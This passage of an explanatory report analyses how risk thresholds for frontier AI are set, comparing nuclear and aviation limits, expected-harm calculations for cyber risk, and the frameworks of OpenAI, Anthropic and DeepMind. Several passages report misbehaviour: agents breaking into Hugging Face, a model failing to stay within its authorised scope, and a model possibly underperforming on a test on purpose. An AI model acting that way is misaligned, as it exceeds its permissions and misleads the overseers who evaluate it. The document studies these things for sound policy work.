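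The figure therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Someone who flies 100 hours a year in aircraft with 100 such types of failure, each exactly at the limit, has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000. That is ten times ONR's lower level for the public and a tenth of its upper level. Much of the difference between one in a billion and one in 10,000 comes from the units rather than from different attitudes to risk.

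A limit on part of a risk should be stricter than the limit on the whole. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US rocket launches, where regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for the combined risk, close to the previous total of 90 in a million. An AI developer that sets separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers also needs to check the total risk they allow.

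### What justifies the numbers

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators choose an acceptable level of risk. Some look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Others copy another industry or country, and a few do a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Copying seems to be the most common, which may explain why so many regulators use the same limit, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year for an individual.

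If regulators agree on a number because they copied it, their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. Where they have copied less, their limits differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in one survey range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

Basing a threshold on risks people already accept has a different weakness. Drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, while people who live near a power station may neither choose its risk nor benefit from it. ONR's upper level is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who are paid to be there. But choosing a factor of ten to reflect that difference, rather than five or fifty, is a judgement.

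The maritime industry is the main example of systematic analysis. Its regulators calculated aviation's benefit to society per death, measuring benefit by the companies' revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. The method also assumes that aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths is acceptable.

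ONR's numbers come partly from industrial data. Its level for accidents that kill 100 people or more comes from a 1990 report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. These origins make the numbers reasonable starting points, but they don't show that a society with different values would have to choose them.

The 2026 draft would also change the meaning of the lower level, renaming it from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level". ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that these levels show where inspectors should spend their time and are not targets for operators. It also proposes raising some of them. For example, the lower level for the annual radiation dose to people outside a site in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts.

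ONR's 2014 guide equates 1 millisievert a year with a risk of death of about 5 in 100,000, so the old level corresponds to a risk of one in a million and the new one to five in a million. The draft still gives one in a million as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk. ONR justifies the change by the doses likely near nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. These are good reasons for not having inspectors pursue very small doses, but they don't show that five times the risk is acceptable. ONR plans to update the framework again after a government panel reports on tolerable nuclear risk.

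The test that applies between the two levels is also disputed. The UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticises an overly conservative culture in nuclear regulation. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, the reviewers want to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The firm quotes a judge who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The UK Government has since promised to apply safety standards proportionately, "including in relation to cost". Under such a test, the operator could probably refuse the £3 million pump, even though both numerical levels would stay the same.

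### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies do roughly what the government did in the power-plant example. A company should first set risk thresholds. It should then use a risk model, which traces how a system's capabilities could lead to harm, to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed those thresholds. These become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly relies on to decide whether to release a system.

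They have five reasons for starting with risk:

- Harm to society is what matters, and a capability threshold may restrict a capability that turns out to be harmless.
- Different dangers can have a common unit, such as expected deaths, so a company need not spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a large one.
- A limit gives a risk estimate consequences, whereas a company can produce an estimate and then ignore it.
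- A company that has set its limit in advance can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable.
- Regulators can set a limit on risk and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, which avoids prescribing safety measures that soon become outdated.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. In the power-plant example, if the true rate of attempts could be ten times lower or higher than the estimate of one in 20 years, the capability threshold could be anywhere from 1.2 to 21 per cent.

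Koessler and colleagues mention three further problems. People can use a general-purpose system in countless ways, and its developer can't be responsible for all of them. Choosing an acceptable level of risk means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and people disagree about both. And if a limit on risk could block a release, the company has a reason to produce a low estimate. A regulator could make underestimating harder by requiring separate outside experts to estimate each step towards an attack, without seeing the others' estimates or the total.

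The disagreement about values is a weak objection, as Koessler and colleagues point out, because a company that releases a system has accepted some level of risk whether or not it has written one down. Uncertainty is a more serious objection, and it remains after moving from risk thresholds to capability thresholds, since the range from 1.2 to 21 per cent came from the risk estimate. But with capability thresholds, people can make that estimate once, before anyone knows how the next model will perform, and let outsiders criticise it. A test can later determine fairly well whether a model reaches 3 per cent.

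For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds and release decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax under its risk model if it has good grounds to distrust the model. This is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it weakens the fourth reason on the list, because a company that can overrule the estimate can still reason its way to the answer it wants. It would help if crossing a risk threshold obliged the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

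### Added risk depends on the baseline

The government in the power-plant example limited the risk that AI adds, not the total risk of an attack. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this approach for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase expressed in absolute numbers, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the size of the increase depends on the baseline with which the new system is compared.

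Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year on a country's hospitals, and a developer may release a model if it adds at most 5. Each of its models is slightly more useful to attackers than the last:

| | Successful attacks a year | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – | – |
| First release | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Second release | 108 | 4 | 8 |
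| Third release | 112 | 4 | 12 |
| Tenth release | 140 | 4 | 40 |

Every model passes if the baseline is the previous release, even though the total risk gradually rises, as the medicines assistant's error rate did. If the baseline is a world without AI, the second model already fails.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either one alone would add 30 attacks a year. Attackers who have one gain little from the other, so both together add 32. Each company can reason that its rival will release anyway, so its own model adds only 2. Both models pass, and neither company attributes the other 30 attacks to its own model. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes the models that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

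The companies' reasoning has some merit. If the rival's model is available and will stay so, holding back the second model prevents only 2 attacks, and the second model's benefits might well be worth that. Comparing a model with what already exists is the right way to judge the effect of a single decision, but judging how much risk the whole industry may impose requires a fixed baseline and a limit on the total.

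A fixed baseline gets harder to use over time. After ten years, nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been without AI, because attackers, defences and hospitals will all have changed. A regulator could use both comparisons, allowing each release a small amount of added risk and capping the sum of these allowances across companies. The cap would also have to count models that individually add almost no risk because a rival has already released a similar one.

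### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put numbers on added harm so that outsiders can compare companies' thresholds. They divide a danger into pathways, such as email fraud or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). For each pathway, the expected harm per year is

*N* × *P* × *h*,

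where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences across all pathways.

With invented numbers for two pathways, the calculation looks like this:

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
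|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud without AI | 1,000,000 | 0.1 per cent | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Email fraud with AI | 1,500,000 | 0.12 per cent | $5,000 | $9 million |
| Ransomware without AI | 200 | 5 per cent | $1 million | $10 million |
| Ransomware with AI | 220 | 8 per cent | $1 million | $17.6 million |

AI adds $4 million of harm through fraud and $7.6 million through ransomware, or $11.6 million in total. Because the factors multiply, a 50 per cent increase in the number of attempts and a 20 per cent increase in the success rate together raise the harm from fraud by 80 per cent.

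The last step adjusts for who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues assign an exposure of 1 to public access through the developer's servers. Stricter access gets a lower number, and a model that anyone can download may get a higher one, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. If checks on customers reduced exposure to 0.1, the added harm in the example would be $1.16 million.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5 per cent of its level with public access (1/67.9). A company that gave access to 1.5 per cent of its customers would still miss the target if many of the attackers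 were among them. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the risk from public access is above the acceptable range and that the risk from use only within the company is clearly below it. The risk from access for vetted customers might be low enough, if audits confirmed that the vetting works.

These figures are mostly judgements by Anterola and colleagues, as they acknowledge. They took the total harm from cybercrime without AI from an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose attempts, success rates and harms for ten pathways so that the products would add up to that total. They also estimated the effect of AI on each pathway and the exposure for each kind of access themselves, and they cite no source for the exposure figures. Every dollar figure is proportional to the outside estimate, so changing only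 that estimate to the low or high end of its interval would make the added harm $14 billion or $136 billion, and the required exposure 7.4 or 0.74 per cent respectively.

They also leave out any benefit to defenders, such as security firms that use the same model to find and fix weaknesses first. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders offset half of the losses from low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they offset all of them, $18.25 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion.

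The true figure could be much higher or much lower than Anterola and colleagues' estimate. They call the estimate an upper bound because it ignores defence, which could make the true figure lower. But they also assume that the number of added attacks is a fraction of the existing number, and they admit that systems which attack on their own, at machine speed, could exceed it.

Their conclusion about public access holds up better than the exact figure. Even if the world total is only $100 billion and defenders cancel all the added low-skill crime, $3.65 billion of added harm remains. But this calculation uses their guesses about how much AI helps skilled attackers, and if those are four times too high, the result drops below $1 billion.

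Comparing expected annual harm with $1 billion is itself a problem, because the Californian figure concerns damage from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up the damage from a year of mostly small ones. A million frauds of $5,000 each come to $5 billion, which is over the threshold, without any catastrophe. But a 1 per cent chance each year of a $50 billion attack has an expected harm of only $500 million, which is under the threshold even though the attack would do fifty times the damage in the definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only to indicate an order of magnitude. The law also uses the figure to define a catastrophe, so anyone using it as a threshold would still have to argue that expected harm of just under $1 billion a year is acceptable.

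Another limitation of expected harm is that it treats many small losses and one huge loss as equal if their averages are equal, which regulators often do not. ONR sets a separate upper level for accidents that kill 100 people or more, and it is a tenth of the one for the death of a single person. A developer following this example would need to limit the chance of a very large attack as well as average harm.

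Adding up the harm from each pathway also ignores the connections between pathways. A stolen password may be the first step in a ransomware attack, so a calculation that counts both may count some of the same harm twice. The steps within a pathway can be connected too. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all attackers manage each. Multiplying the two rates gives a quarter who complete the attack, which is correct only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the other. If the same skilled half manage both steps, half complete the attack, which is twice the estimate.

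Anterola and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with an attack tree or a causal graph. One kind of causal graph is a Bayesian network, in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that lead to it. Analysts can use one to represent a skilled attacker who does well at every step, and can update the whole network when they get new evidence about one part of it. But they need many more probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight instead of one, and if experts have to guess all eight, the answer may be no more accurate despite the better structure.

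As a minimum threshold for cyber capabilities, Anterola and colleagues would tighten safeguards once a model has shown that it can complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. They say this rule would stand even if the dollar estimates of harm changed. The calculation gives a reason to care about that capability and shows which safeguards to audit, which is close to the modest role that Koessler and colleagues recommend for risk estimates.

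### Why the method gives no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons and concluded that they could not yet derive a threshold. For cybercrime, records of breaches and losses, along with tests in which models attack practice networks, provide some evidence about each of the three factors. For biological attacks, the number of sophisticated attempts in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate for a complete attack, and the number of deaths per success is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these factors, and a careful procedure can improve their estimates, but nobody can check the result against observed attacks.

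The probability of a rare event can sometimes be calculated. Major nuclear accidents are rare, but ONR expects operators of complex plants to estimate how likely they are. Operators calculate this from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. A biological attack also consists of steps, from planning to delivery, but researchers have few measured rates for them. Attackers, unlike pumps, would also adapt to obstacles.

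The structure of an attack still shows what is worth measuring. Suppose an attack has three steps with success rates of 50, 2 and 5 per cent, so 0.05 per cent of attempts succeed. An AI system that makes the first step certain only doubles the overall rate, to 0.1 per cent, while one that raises the second step from 2 to 20 per cent increases it tenfold, to 0.5 per cent. AI has helped most with planning and knowledge so far, and the remaining barriers are mainly physical or depend on hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because laboratory automation may erode those barriers and attackers sometimes have alternative routes past a step. For example, two independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a combined chance of almost 10 per cent.

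The available tests don't fill the gap. In a controlled exercise by the research institute RAND, teams with access to the language models of the time produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people wrote laboratory protocols with and without a model. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

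They do describe what a future threshold could look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each of the difficult steps, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainties. Stricter safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in the success rate exceeded a factor chosen beforehand, such as 2.

This would be easier to calculate than expected deaths because it requires neither the number of attempts nor the number of victims. But it replaces a limit on harm with a limit on a ratio, which Koessler and colleagues advise against. If one attack is likely every 10,000 years, doubling its chance of success may add very little risk. If one is likely every 20 years and could kill a million people, raising its chance of success by a tenth may add far too much. With a threshold set at a factor of 2, only the first increase would count as dangerous.

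The common unit that Koessler and colleagues hoped for is also missing, since the cyber calculation is in dollars and the biological one would be in deaths. Anterola and colleagues connect the two units through the Californian definition, which covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Treating these thresholds as equivalent would value a death at about $20 million. The legislators may not have intended that, and a company that used this rate to divide its safety budget between cyber and biological risks would have to justify it on other grounds.

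## The capability thresholds that AI developers and laws use

AI developers published capability thresholds before anyone had found a reliable way to derive them from an acceptable level of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023. In 2024 the leading companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Other developers then wrote their own frameworks. Most frameworks describe dangerous capabilities and the precautions each capability requires. METR compared twelve such policies in December 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

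OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the most closely studied frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used it to classify a model in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues used that version when they compared the three companies in July 2026.

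OpenAI has two capability levels for each danger. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a High model needs safeguards before deployment, while a Critical one needs them during development. A very capable model can do damage before release, for example if somebody steals it or it breaks out of a test environment.

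### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred.

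Both thresholds describe a capability, but the upper one also has a fixed baseline. Anthropic asks whether the team would have needed the specialist if the best AI models were still those of 2023. OpenAI's High level for biology also has a fixed baseline, since it concerns help that would let novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixed baselines keep small increases from adding up unnoticed. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High level, Anthropic's lower threshold and Google DeepMind's first level for such weapons describe roughly the same capability.

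At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections, including programs that screen requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. At the upper threshold, it promises protections at least as strong for a wider range of uses, and it will share policy recommendations about the most worrying routes to such weapons.

Anthropic also states what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold. For novel weapons, it says a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic commits to this standard only if its competitors do the same, and on its own promises only a weaker set of measures at the same threshold. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the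 pace of AI development.

### Cyber operations

OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, also describe capabilities, and neither has a baseline. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

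A model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if its help with high-impact attacks is enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could be High by OpenAI's definition without crossing this threshold. For example, a model that can automate break-ins at ordinary companies would have the capability OpenAI describes, but expected harm may hardly rise if those companies use the same model to fix the security holes first.

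DeepMind's criterion is harder to apply than OpenAI's because it is close to a risk threshold. A tester can check whether a model completes an attack on a practice network, but DeepMind has to estimate how many real attacks will follow and how much damage they will do, and then decide what counts as severe.

None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is about cyber operations. In 2025 the policy described worrying cyber capabilities but left the exact threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic still tests its models for these capabilities, but no test result commits it to any particular safeguard.

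Both approaches were tested in practice in April 2026. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cyber, so the company had to have safeguards in place before release. In the same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model for which it had no formal cyber threshold. Anthropic nevertheless kept the model from the general public and gave access only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later cited the delay as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. thezvi, whose blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is often critical of the company, accepts that the delay came at substantial cost.

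Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, was more cautious than OpenAI in this case. But nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy, and if it had released Mythos to everyone, critics could not have accused it of breaking a commitment about cyber capabilities. OpenAI's critics could at least ask whether GPT-5.5's safeguards were good enough for a High model.

### What followed when Astra reached Critical

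On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Before it had a firm answer, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor Astra wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests.

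Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Under the new monitoring rules, staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covers.

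OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the findings about Astra and an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI might have paused some of this training even without a Critical level in its framework.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI still began releasing the model that month, as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

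A threshold agreed in advance is less useful if the developer still has to work out its response when a model reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had said little about how the company would respond to a Critical model. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the company had not yet worked this out. OpenAI defined some of its new security requirements only in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate layers of protection for research, internal use and release.

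Capability thresholds also do not cover every reason for holding a model back. OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a fault in the model's behaviour, which a less capable model could also have.

### Three thresholds for the pace of AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare. All three companies therefore have a threshold for a change of pace:

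| | How much faster | For how long | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | Two years' progress in one year | Progress without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI | Five times as fast | "Several months" | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Not stated | "Historical rates" |

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Version 3.4 has a stricter baseline than earlier versions, because progress must be both twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations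 of models.

OpenAI's version concerns "generational" improvements, such as the step from its model o1 to o3. A model crosses the threshold if it brings about such improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. This is one of two signs of the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. The other is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, which might appear before anyone could measure several months of faster progress.

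Google DeepMind's threshold is met when its model has been used to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating" as a result. Reaching it calls for the third in a series of security levels. "Substantially" could mean one and a half times or five times the old rate, and DeepMind has left the choice of number for later.

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Faster researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year at double the rate must do the same. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model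 felt about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI, but progress had not quite doubled.

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an eleven-week investigation with access to confidential data. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, based on a composite of benchmark scores, with an interval that includes values above and below 2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

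The figure of 1.9 also does not measure exactly what Anthropic's threshold does. If AI was already helping noticeably before October 2025, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the multiple would be higher. But Anthropic also compares progress with its fastest earlier period, which could make the multiple lower.

People who applied the threshold to this evidence reached different conclusions. Cotra (2026) thought that Anthropic had already crossed it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

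On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

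The determination was possible because Anthropic's criterion covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. This allows an earlier warning, but it also makes the determination depend on Anthropic's own forecast.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to more security, oversight and reporting, but not to a pause in research. For example, it will keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for problems, and have outside experts review its risk reports. It will also do ambitious security research and systematically test how its models behave. One measure, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, was already in place. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed the system in October 2026, after comparing it with the efforts of outsiders it rewards for finding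 such workarounds.

### A floor that all three companies could accept

Anterola and colleagues wanted a threshold for AI research that outsiders could check and that all three companies had already implicitly accepted. They propose that a company crosses it when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. The rate of progress is the gain in ECI score between two of a company's leading models, released at least three months apart, divided by the time between their releases. This rate is then compared with the company's earlier trend, which has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because a moving baseline would rise as progress accelerated.

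Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using ECI scores that they read from Anthropic's own charts:

| Models compared | Gain in points | Days | Points per year | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the trend) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

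The last comparison doesn't count because it covers less than three months, but it would not have reached five either. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 instead of 161 to cross the threshold. Scores read from a chart are imprecise, but errors of a point or two would not change this result.

OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the trend for "several months". Anterola and colleagues show that, if "several months" means three, a company at this pace gains as much extra progress as one that meets Anthropic's threshold of twice the trend for a year. The first company makes 15 months' worth of normal progress in three months and the second makes 24 months' worth in a year, so both gain 12 extra months.

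The two thresholds are still not equally strict. A company that progresses at five times the trend for three months and then at the normal rate for nine makes 15 + 9 = 24 months of progress, so it has also doubled its rate over the year. But a company can progress at twice the trend for three years, making six years of progress, without ever reaching five times the trend.

The common floor triggers only when the most permissive of the three definitions does, which is a weakness of any floor that every company already accepts. If three people think a driver is going too fast above 50, 60 and 70 miles an hour respectively, all three agree only above 70. By November 2026, Anthropic had declared its own threshold met at roughly double its old pace, far below five times that pace.

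Mythos Preview's score on the test reflects research that Anthropic did before it had the model to help, so any acceleration the model causes will appear only in later models' scores. The test also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a large increase in computing power might produce the same scores. Anterola and colleagues don't think this matters much, because faster progress makes other dangers arrive sooner whatever its cause.

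The floor would be useful mainly against companies that weaken their definitions or have none. Anterola and colleagues want companies to still be free to set stricter thresholds. But if competition pushed every company down to the floor, a sustained tripling of the pace of AI progress would not trigger any company's threshold.

### Compute as a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold involves no test of what the model can do. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

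Compute is a practical measure for a threshold because developers can calculate it before training starts, regulators can check it from records, and a model can't stay below the limit by performing badly on purpose. But it is only a rough proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could get the same capability after two years with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵. A specialised biological model might also be dangerous with far less compute.

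These weaknesses are less serious because the threshold is used only to decide which developers have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and not which models are acceptable. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change it. The threshold works much as the four-fifths rule did in employment law, by selecting cases for closer examination.

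Developers then have to decide what risk is acceptable. They can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer chooses where to set these tiers, but it must justify its choice and allow a safety margin.

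### California's reliance on developers' own frameworks

The Californian figures that Anterola and colleagues used, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, come from the law SB 53. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

The figures define how bad a catastrophe is, but SB 53 sets no limit on how likely one may be. For example, it has no cutoff between a model with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to 51 deaths and one with a one-in-ten chance. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, a risk threshold combines severity and likelihood, and SB 53 specifies only severity.

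SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives developers some reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" measures at "severe" risk than a promise of a specific safeguard at a specific test score.

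The figures in SB 53 are also far below those that companies had in mind. Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A weapon that could kill 5,000 people would exceed SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe a hundredfold but fall far short of Anthropic's. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the term, and the company deals with laws such as SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

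The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes this separation in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces. He calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the main policy, with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, the stricter promises are in the main policy, which the law is less likely to enforce.

### How clearly frameworks define acceptable risk

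Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve company frameworks in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave each a weight, and scored every company on every criterion. They published relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements alongside each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

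All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state this tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, then translate it into measurable signs of danger and matching safeguard requirements. They found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Outsiders must then infer a company's tolerance from the safeguards it chooses.

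The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, so Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview would have earned no credit under a criterion about cyber thresholds. The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement and the weight given to each criterion. Several companies have since changed their policies, and Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a version that it replaced in February 2026.

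Companies could fairly defend leaving out a probability of catastrophe by saying that nobody can estimate it. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they would also have accepted measurable conditions in words. Anthropic wrote such a condition without a probability when it defined a well-resourced team as having millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes.

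They also worry that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic has since made some of its own commitments depend on what competitors do, though it publishes the stricter standard alongside them.

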